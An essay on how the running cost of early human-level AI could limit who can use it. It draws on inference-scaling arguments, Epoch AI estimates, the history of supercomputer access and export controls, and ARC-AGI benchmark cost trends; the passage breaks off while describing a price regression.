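# Access to early human-level AI when it is costly to run

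## What it costs to run an AI system, and why cost decides who can use it

A human-level AI system can do a given job about as well as a skilled person, however much it costs to run. The first such systems may need large amounts of computing power for every hour of work. If so, only a few AI developers, rich companies and governments will be able to use them at scale. Fairly simple arithmetic about computer chips partly determines who would get access, who would decide, and how long the restriction would last.

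### How a model runs

Developers train a model by passing a very large body of text through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. The developer can then copy the weights like any other file. Running the finished model on a task is called inference.

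A model takes in and produces text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. Each new token requires roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 50 billion and 300 billion weights per token, or 100 billion to 600 billion operations. This work runs on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a common unit of measurement. Reasoning models, now the dominant kind, produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer, and every token in that chain adds to the cost.

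A copy is one running instance of a model, working on one task at a time. Anyone who has the model's weights can run as many copies as the available accelerators can support.

Epoch AI estimated how many human workers GPT-5's output was equivalent to. It put OpenAI's inference capacity at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and used that and ChatGPT's traffic to reach a figure of around 19 trillion tokens a day. Converting tokens into days of human work was harder, and Epoch AI used two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to that of some 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that the testing organisation METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically spent 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million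 workers. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

The interval is so wide that the median is only a rough guide, and the estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. Seven million workers on 480,000 accelerators is about fifteen workers per accelerator, so in late 2025 one worker's daily output on those tasks took roughly a fifteenth of an accelerator's daily capacity. The concern about access is that the first human-level systems may need far more computing power to do a worker's job.

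### What "human-level" means for a machine with uneven skills

No AI system has the same spread of abilities as a person. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 could translate a text with far fewer tokens than the equivalent human thinking time would suggest, but that AI could not do many other tasks that people could, however much inference it used. A single date on which AI "reaches human level" therefore doesn't mean very much.

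Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, acknowledges the difficulty but keeps the term in a narrower form. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (published February 2025, revised October 2025), he asks of each job whether the first system that can do it better than people will cost more or less than the wage for that job. The answer can differ between occupations. A system might cost a hundredth as much as the translators it could replace, but more than the engineers it could replace.

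In 2025, AI usually cost less than a person for software work. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 for a person and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found a much wider range, from 40 cents to $350 for work that a human engineer would do in an hour for $120, though Ord suspected that the prices behind the highest figures were too high.

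Almost anyone who could afford an employee can afford an AI that costs less than the employee's wage. Most employers with an ordinary vacancy won't pay more than the wage, so above it the market shrinks to buyers with unusual needs or budgets. A company may pay several times the wage for speed, or for a skill it can't hire.

### Ord's argument: the same chips, fewer copies

Ord starts from a scenario that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Amodei imagined "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is a higher bar than human-level as defined above. He expected that the resources used to train it could then run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and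 write one in perhaps twenty. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

The estimate of millions of copies is based on the hardware used for training. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability, takes an enormous number of accelerators. When training ends, those accelerators are free to run copies of the model. If each copy needs very little hardware, the number of copies goes from zero to millions almost immediately.

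Ord doubts that each copy will need so little hardware. That depends on how the model came to be so capable.

For years developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, with more computing power and more text. By late 2024 there were reports from the leading companies that this was producing smaller gains than before. At about the same time OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that scored higher on a difficult mathematics test when it used more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, on each question. Inference compute could apparently substitute for training compute, though the equivalence is rough. The revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that using ten times more inference on a task can have the same effect as three to ten times more pre-training. The February version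 suggests a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference would be equivalent to about 25 times more pre-training.

A developer can reach the same capability by spending more on training or more on inference. It pays for training once and can spread that cost over all later users, but it pays for inference on every task. Suppose a new model reaches human level because each copy uses a hundred times more inference compute than it otherwise would. On launch day, the developer's existing accelerators can run only 1% as many copies, and so handle only 1% as many tasks, as they could with an equally capable model whose ability came from pre-training.

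Ord adds that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies a hundred times slower. Systems that would have worked at 10 to 100 times human speed might then be slower than people. Either way, the total human-equivalent work per day is the same, and that total determines how much of the world the new model can affect in its first months.

Each copy of an AI system costs more to run if it needs more chips. Every tenfold increase in inference may raise the running cost by up to ten times, and Ord thinks this could lead to an initial period when human-level AI costs more than the equivalent human labour. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could provide 7 million digital workers and do an hour of debugging for $1–10. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, there would be only 70,000 digital workers, and the hour of debugging would cost $100–1,000, compared with $50–100 for a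 person.

If human-level AI were cheap to run, its owner would deploy it at a large profit, spend the profit on more accelerators and run more copies. A system that costs more than the people it replaces earns no such profit on ordinary work, so this loop starts slowly or not at all. Ord sees a benefit in this, since policymakers could watch demonstrations and researchers could do safety work on such systems before they had transformed anything.

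For some years, rich and poor users had much the same AI assistant. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money will buy a better Coca-Cola than the one the bum on the corner is drinking. Once extra inference buys better answers, richer users can get a better assistant. Poorer users are somewhat less excluded than they might be, because the amount of inference, unlike training, can be adjusted for each task. A user can spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. A small laboratory that needs five very good answers a year may be able to buy them, even if it couldn't afford to run many such systems all day.

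How much of this comes true depends on how much extra inference improves results, which Ord's arithmetic can't determine. It helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in parts of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It may help much less elsewhere. Many techniques also stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computing power, though developers have been raising that limit.

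The more serious difficulty, which Ord also raises, is that developers can use heavy inference during training. They let a model work at great length, then train a new model to reach the same answers without the long working. This process, called distillation, replaces an expense on every future use with a one-off cost. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the precedent. It played best with an expensive search through possible moves, but after many rounds of such training it reached professional level with no search at all. If distillation works comparably well for general models, copies become cheap to run, and Amodei's millions of copies become affordable again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, which would erase a hundredfold premium in two or three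 years.

So Ord's argument is conditional, and it is strongest as a claim about the first months or years after a capability appears. A two-year restriction could still matter a great deal to the people it excluded.

### Ten thousand copies or a million

Two formulas carry most of the argument:

copies = accelerators available ÷ accelerators per copy

cost of one copy per hour = accelerators per copy × hourly price of one accelerator

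This example uses illustrative numbers to compare two AI systems for a developer with a million accelerators at $3 an hour each. One system needs 100 accelerators per copy, and the other needs only one.

| Accelerators per copy | Copies | Cost per copy, per hour | Cost per copy, per year without pause | Cost of all copies, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | $300 | about $2.6 million | about $26 billion |
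| 1 | 1,000,000 | $3 | about $26,000 | about $26 billion |

The last column is the same in both rows because the developer owns the same chips and faces the same bill whichever system it runs. A high cost per copy therefore needn't be a problem for the developer if the work is valuable enough, but it limits who else can use the system. A village school could run a copy through the working day at $3 an hour, but at $300 an hour a buyer needs work that is consistently worth more than that, and only 10,000 copies are available.

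How much work a copy does in an hour depends on its speed. If a copy that costs $300 an hour works at human speed, it costs two and a half times as much as Ord's $120-an-hour engineer. If it works ten times faster, it does an hour of the engineer's work in six minutes, for $30. Copies can also run day and night, so 10,000 of them at human speed would get through 30,000 eight-hour working days every 24 hours. Amodei's copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed, would each do the work of a small department. Any estimate of the cost of a copy should therefore state its speed.

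Two of the inputs, the rental price and the number of accelerators, are close to real values. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newest chips cost more, with a median on-demand price of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, but each does more work, so a copy should need fewer. For comparison with the million accelerators, Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

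The figure of 100 accelerators per copy is invented. It represents a system that reaches human level only by using a very large amount of computing power for inference. The 2025 estimates are all far lower, such as one accelerator for every fifteen workers. Improvements in software and chip design also keep reducing the number of accelerators each copy needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could do nearly twice as much of this work as a year before.

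Chip rent is also only the minimum price of access. A developer selling access will want to recover training costs and make a profit, and each hour a reserved copy sits idle adds to the price of the hours it works.

### Why high running costs might help smaller suppliers

Ord thinks expensive inference may work against the largest of the companies that sell AI. So far, selling AI has resembled selling software, with a huge cost up front and a small cost for each additional customer. The company with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost. It can set prices that smaller rivals can't match, and the industry ends up with a handful of firms.

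Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training. The large one handles a billion tasks and the small one 100 million, so training adds $1 to the cost of each task at the large company and $10 at the small one. If inference costs ten cents a task, the totals are $1.10 and $10.10, and the small company can't compete. If inference costs $10 a task, the totals are $11 and $20. The gap is still $9, but the small company's cost per task is now less than twice the large company's, rather than about nine times as high, and a small company with a good speciality might survive that.

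Copies of an AI system can run in many scattered data centres, whereas training works best with all the accelerators in one place. A supplier that only runs copies therefore doesn't need a giant site with its own power plant. The leading developers also don't hold all the hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

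Ord rightly qualifies this whole idea with a "perhaps". A small supplier must still train a model worth running or use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. (Ord also notes that stolen weights are worth less when the thief must pay for inference.) It must also compete for accelerators with buyers who can sign contracts years ahead. And more suppliers would lower prices only to a point. Competition can reduce a supplier's profit margin, but if a copy needs 100 accelerators at $3 an hour each, the price won't stay below $300 an hour for long.

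### Price, shortage and refusal

Any of three barriers may keep someone from using a costly AI system, and people discussing access often treat them as one.

The barrier in the table above is a high price. The system is for sale, but the buyer can't afford it or doesn't have work that would justify the price. A larger budget, a grant or a government subsidy solves the problem immediately, and so does a fall in the cost of inference.

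In a physical shortage, the chips are already in use, so a latecomer may not be able to get any right away, even with enough money. This happened in the accelerator rental market early in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on rented chips and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a long commitment, as sold out from February to April. Yet the composite price index for the same chip stayed around $2.80 an hour in February and March. Someone who looked only at that index would have seen an affordable chip, even though none were available on demand.

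The shortage could be far worse for systems that rely on very long reasoning. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, says that going from no thinking time to one minute per question was affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes on everyday questions. When capacity runs short, somebody has to ration it, which may mean raising the price until enough customers drop out, setting quotas, keeping a queue, or choosing which customers to serve.

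A developer may also refuse access even when it has a working model, spare accelerators and a customer ready to pay. It may fear that the customer will misuse the system or fail to keep it secure, it may want to keep a commercial advantage, or a government may have told it to refuse. A bigger budget or a new data centre would not help the customer, because access depends on the company or government changing its policy.

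The barriers overlap. A developer short of chips has to choose among its customers and may well do so on grounds of safety or strategy, so a single rejection can reflect both a real shortage and a deliberate exclusion. Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another in public. One way to tell the barriers apart is to ask what would happen if the developer's supply of accelerators doubled overnight. A shortage would ease or disappear, and a high price might fall somewhat, though not below the cost of the chips that each copy occupies, but a refusal to sell would remain. The owner of the 10,000 copies could rent them all out at $300 an hour or use them all for its own research, in which case a customer with $300 would still get no access.

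## Early computers and supercomputers, 1945 to the 1990s

For about four decades after 1945, the fastest computers cost as much as a large building, and few organisations owned one. Scientists and engineers elsewhere had to borrow time on one or manage without. Price, shortage and refusal all limited access. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI system that works but costs too much for most people to run.

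### ENIAC and the weapons designers

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, because its staff could not calculate firing tables fast enough. Gunners used these tables to aim, and every combination of gun and shell needed its own. *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (U.S. Army Ordnance Corps, 1961) reports that the first contract with the University of Pennsylvania, in June 1943, committed $61,700, and that nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22. The machine weighed thirty tons and had 19,000 vacuum tubes. Lokke (2007), in *Early Computing and Its Impact on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, estimates that ENIAC needed less than a minute for a calculation that took a person with a mechanical calculator a day or two.

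ENIAC started working after the war had ended, and its first job was a problem from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb, rather than gunnery. The American Physical Society's *December 1945* dates this first run to 10 December 1945. The program is still secret, but Archer (2017), in *Seventy Years of Computing in the Nuclear Weapons Program*, a talk to student interns at Los Alamos, describes it as a calculation for the "Super", an early idea for a hydrogen bomb.

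Los Alamos probably got to use ENIAC first because of personal connections. John von Neumann, a mathematician who did research for both the army and Los Alamos, had joined the ENIAC project in 1944, and Archer names him as one of three people behind the first calculation. ENIAC was later used for weather prediction, cosmic-ray studies and wind-tunnel design as well as ballistics. The army switched it off in October 1955, after 80,223 hours of operation, because newer machines did the same work more cheaply.

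Los Alamos kept borrowing computers, and in Archer's account it "hijacked" almost every one of the first generation, including those at the National Bureau of Standards and the Census Bureau. The physicist Kenneth Ford, whose recollections Lokke quotes, worked nights in 1952 on the Bureau of Standards' computer in Washington, from about 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., to predict the yield of Mike, the first full test of a hydrogen bomb design, due that November. The program gave 7 megatons, and the actual yield was 10.

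### The first customers

The weapons laboratories soon had their own computers, usually before anyone else. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in September 1952. Lokke records that the physicist Edward Teller, one of its founders, had already ordered a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. According to Archer, Los Alamos had serial number two of the IBM 701 and serial number one of the IBM 704, the IBM Stretch and the Cray-1.

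| Machine | First delivery | Price | Number built | First customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | $487,000 | 1 | US Army |
| LARC | 1960 | $6 million | 2 | Livermore |
| IBM Stretch | 1961 | $7.8 million, cut from $13.5 million | 9 | Los Alamos |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | about $8 million | more than 80 | Los Alamos |

The laboratories got the first machines largely because they committed money before there was anything to buy, which was risky. Cole writes in *The Remington Rand Univac LARC* that LARC, the Livermore Advanced Research Computer, needed a new building. The computer also arrived about two years late. Hardy recalls in *The IBM 7030 (STRETCH)* that Livermore had also ordered a Stretch by about 1958.

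Stretch disappointed too. IBM had promised Los Alamos a machine 100 times faster than its predecessor and delivered one that was 30 to 40 times faster, so it cut the price and lost money on every sale. Weapons designers still gained a great deal. Evaluating one design often took more than 100 billion arithmetical operations, which IBM says had needed six months on the fastest earlier computers and took Stretch about a day. (That would be a gain of about 180 times, which is hard to square with the other figure.)

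IBM offered the Stretch to private companies, but at a price so high that it had no need to turn anyone away. A system sold for more than $10 million or rented for more than $300,000 a month, according to the IT History Society's *IBM 7030 Data Processing System* (2015). The Computer History Museum's *Exhibits At the Museum* lists only government agencies and government contractors among the buyers, including the Weather Service and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States. Weapons laboratories in Britain and France also bought machines.

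The hardware was only part of the cost of using a computer. *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), part of a survey of American computers by the army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, lists a staff of 49 for Livermore's machine, including 25 programmers and 18 engineers. Livermore offered to rent spare time to "qualified outside organizations". A slower computer was enough for most customers, though. The same maker's UNIVAC Solid State cost about $350,000 in its basic form, and in 1961 there were 190 in use and 300 on order.

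Being first also gave the laboratories some influence over later machines. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* concludes that, as customers and sponsors, they played a major part in shaping what people mean by a supercomputer but had much less influence on the details of design. Other users then had to fit their problems to machines whose makers had weapons calculations in mind.

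### Researchers without a machine

Scientists outside these laboratories could get computing time through time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s and let many people at separate terminals use one machine at once. Companies called service bureaus also sold time to anyone who could pay. But these arrangements did not provide enough access to the fastest machines.

The *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) examined the problem for the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. Its partial inventory lists 42 of the most powerful computers at American sites, counting those on order. Eleven were for weapons research and two for the NSA. Oil companies had five and service bureaus three. Universities had four, but only two of the universities had theirs running. West German universities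 had three and British universities two. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, ended up using an American-made Cray-1 at the Max Planck Institute in West Germany, according to Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U*.

Lax traces the shortage of computers at American universities to 1972, when NSF ended its programme for university computing facilities. At about the same time IBM, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department, withdrew its generous discounts for universities. No American campus received a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, though several foreign universities had access to one.

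Some supercomputers stood partly idle while leading scientists complained that they couldn't get time on one. Service bureaus had capacity to sell, but Lax found that academic and government researchers made little use of it. They lacked money for computing, thought the price too high and had no fast network connection, so doubling the number of supercomputers would have done little for them.

Scientists had better access to computers when a shared facility had its own budget. In fields such as fusion and atmospheric science, federal agencies paid for a national centre and let researchers connect remotely. More than 900 people from 80 institutions used the computers of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado in a single year. Access stayed minimal in fields where scientists had to pay for computing out of individual grants, because money spent on computer time could not be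 spent on salaries.

NSF acted fairly quickly on the report. It budgeted $6 million in fiscal year 1984 to give researchers access to existing machines, and in 1985 it announced four university centres, at Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and the University of California at San Diego. Time put the grant at $200 million and said a network would link the centres to some 30 other universities, giving thousands of researchers more computing power. University scientists got this national system nine years after Los Alamos received the first Cray-1.

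Demand also kept growing. In 1988 NSF set aside $1.5 million for time on machines outside its centres. It received 23 requests, all for a single Cray-2 in Minnesota, which together came to more time than the money could buy. Four decades after the Lax Report, *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) finds that access has broadened. Its remaining complaints concern training, the upkeep of scientific software, and hardware that increasingly suits the commercial market better than science.

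### Export controls and the moving threshold

Foreign governments and their laboratories faced outright refusal. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only major makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries too. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that such controls were fairly simple before the 1990s, when only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them.

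To distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers, officials measured machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export any above a set limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The later rows in this table apply to a middle group of about fifty countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

| Year announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
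|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted five revisions to the export threshold between 1993 and August 2000, and two more followed within eighteen months. The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an office worker might have had thirty to sixty times the computing power that counted as a supercomputer in 1992. The 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A common server with 32 of these chips ran at exactly that speed.

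Buyers could also get round the limit by linking small machines. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, although the limit for a single machine was 28,000, and it concluded that the controls were ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos said, however, that a cluster was much harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

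Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for its weapons laboratory at Sarov after the United States had refused to license such sales. It agreed to move them to a commercial centre after two years of negotiation. A Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. The computer went back to the United States in 1997.

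The controls may still have had some effect. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit CoCom with some, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc confirmed how poor its technology was. Central planning must also have contributed to that weakness, and they don't separate the two causes. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1996 relaxation for relying on a study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers had become uncontrollable. Two years later the evidence on clusters was much stronger. The controls seem to have had their best chance of working while two countries made all the machines and the machines were too large and rare to lose track of.

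### What the early machines were worth

Nuclear weapons are the obvious place to look for a decisive advantage from early computers. The first atomic bombs did not depend on electronic computers. Their designers used slide rules, punched-card machines and people with desk calculators. The hydrogen bomb was a harder problem, and Lokke argues that it was too complex to design with these methods.

The Soviet record makes that doubtful, at least as a general rule. The United States tested Mike, a two-stage thermonuclear bomb, in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller thermonuclear bomb of a different design, for which teams of people had done most of the calculations by hand. It tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955, by which time Soviet designers had electronic computers. The American lead in this more powerful type of bomb therefore lasted about three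 years. Soviet espionage and the strength of Soviet physics complicate the comparison, but early American access to computers plainly did not prevent a determined rival from developing thermonuclear weapons.

France bought a Stretch computer for weapons research, while China could not buy one. Yet France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, fourteen months after China.

Computers probably mattered more for later nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite experts who consider advanced machines necessary for successive generations of more sophisticated weapons. Simulation can also replace some nuclear tests, which saves money and hides progress from other countries. But it depends on data from earlier tests, which few states have, so a country that acquired a supercomputer without that data would have gained much less.

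It is hard to judge how much codebreakers gained from early access to computers. The NSA received a customised Stretch in 1962, so it clearly thought the expense worthwhile. But there is little public evidence of what its machines achieved, because a codebreaking success is useful only while the other side doesn't know about it. Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret for about thirty years.

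Electronic computers made it possible to calculate a weather forecast before the weather arrived, which could hardly have been done by hand. During the First World War, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson spent six weeks manually calculating how the air pressure at one place would change over six hours, and his answer was wrong. Lokke attributes the error mainly to Richardson's method, but even a correct forecast would have been six weeks late. Forecasters generally published the computers' results, so people could benefit from a supercomputer in another country without having access to it.

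Competing businesses could usually buy the same computers. BRL's *UNIVAC II* (1961) reports that Metropolitan Life had four UNIVAC II computers for billing, payroll and mortality studies, and also lists Pacific Mutual, another insurer, as a user. Aircraft makers later had similar access to supercomputers. Lax reports that design on a supercomputer produced a wing section with 40% less drag than earlier experimental methods had. Boeing used supercomputers for the wings of its 767, and Airbus used them for its A310. This large technical gain therefore gave neither company an obvious lead over the other, though a manufacturer without a supercomputer would have been at a serious disadvantage.

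### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Early computers replaced very few skilled workers. They took over the work of people, many of them women, who did arithmetic at desk calculators and whose job title was "computer", but they increased the need for other skilled workers. Setting up and checking a new problem on ENIAC could take weeks, and LARC needed its 49 staff. An organisation without physicists or engineers had little use for either machine.

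A human-level AI would supply much of the skilled labour itself. A small firm could give it a job that none of its staff knew how to do. Many more people would therefore want access than ever wanted a Cray, and they would lose more by going without it. Los Alamos could calculate faster than its rivals but still had to recruit its physicists one at a time, so the history of early computers may understate the advantage of access to such an AI.

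A customer in 1950 could not rent a computer from the other side of the world. Ford had to be in Washington at night to use one. Even in 1982, when researchers at 75 sites could send work to the atmospheric centre in Colorado, many American scientists had no fast connection to a supercomputer. A modern AI developer can sell a single hour of use to a customer almost anywhere, and the customer needs no building or maintenance crew. That makes access much easier to give, but also easier to take away. After IBM's computers reached Sarov, American officials needed two years to get them moved, whereas a company that runs the model in its own data centre can close an account in minutes.

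Designs for early computers also circulated fairly freely. Von Neumann's 1945 plan for a successor to ENIAC reached many readers, and governments and scientific institutions around the world built seventeen machines similar to his later computer at Princeton, according to the Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern*. Each government or institution still had to build its own hardware. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may keep its methods and weights secret, but anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at once and needs only enough accelerators to run them.

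Access to AI could also spread faster. The export threshold, a rough guide to what ordinary buyers could get, about doubled each year between 1992 and 2002, rising roughly a thousandfold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year, which would amount to a thousandfold drop in three to four and a half years. A university that waited nine years for its supercomputer might wait only three or four for an equivalent AI system, if that rate holds and the owner is willing to sell.

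## OpenAI's o3 and the price of the best performance since 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a reasoning model that came close to human scores on a set of puzzles that earlier language models had failed to solve. At its highest setting it used thousands of dollars' worth of inference on each puzzle. The model is long obsolete, but its demonstration is unusually well documented. Outsiders published how many tokens o3 used and what they had paid people to solve the same kind of puzzle. Later models have been tested on the same puzzles, so the price of reaching o3's score can be tracked over almost two years.

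### The puzzles and the two settings

The AI researcher François Chollet published the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. General language models' scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the test.

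The foundation tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two levels of computing power that OpenAI had chosen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now gives these results:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High | 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

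ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. At its low setting, o3 cost about five times that much, and at its high setting about 900 times. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day of human thought, 57 million tokens is about 240 days of thinking about one puzzle. The high setting solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles than the low one and cost $453,000 more, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle.

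These dollar figures are estimates and have changed a lot. OpenAI had not announced a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens o3 used by another OpenAI model's price per token. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original estimate for the low setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The original estimate for the high setting was about $3,400 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry. This raised the estimate for the high setting to as much as $30,000 a puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, and for the low setting to about $200, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again,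 to the price of o3-pro, which produced the figures in the table.

The amount of computing was the same throughout. None of the estimates reveals what OpenAI itself spent on chips.

Heavy inference also wasn't the only way to get a high score. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize noted that a large collection of cheap competition programs could together reach 81% on a separate private set.

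Customers never got to use the demonstration version of o3 that scored 87.5%, even if they were willing to pay $4,560 per puzzle. OpenAI released a different model under the name o3 in April 2025 and said it did not have the same level of computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI may have judged that too few customers would pay for the demonstration version, or it may have lacked the chips to offer it widely.

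### What the same score cost later

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025, almost the same as o3's low setting, for $0.49 a puzzle. The more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think had exactly the same score as o3's high setting. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives its cost as "presumably" $44. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at its lowest setting for $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That was about 6,800 times cheaper than o3 and less than a seventh of what people had been paid. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at 98.5%.

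Prices for other kinds of work probably won't fall that fast. Making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle was extravagant, so there was a lot of waste to remove, and developers knew exactly what kind of puzzle to train for.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, went through a milder version of the same cycle. The released o3 scored under 3% on it. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that used OpenAI's models to produce many candidate solutions and choose among them. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, while a panel of people cost $17. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.1% for $2.74. (The panel's official score is 100%, but this means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that anyone solved them all.)

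ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, and AI was still expensive to run on them in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. The set contains 55 games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so Astra cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize had paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game.

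It was still a huge improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the model had scored 7.8% two months earlier, in a test that cost close to $20,000.

More reasoning can also lower the total cost. In Astra's results, the whole test cost $17,332 with the most reasoning at each step and $23,457 with none, probably because a model that reasons before it moves needs fewer moves.

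### Cheaper every year, and more expensive every year

The o3 puzzles are only one test, and an unusual one. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026), covers three others: GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software faults. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model had used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price available at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. They found the prices in archived web pages.

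For each test they then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The last coefficient, c, measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The score is on a logistic scale, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for much more than one from 50% to 55%. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible customer would have little reason to buy the others.

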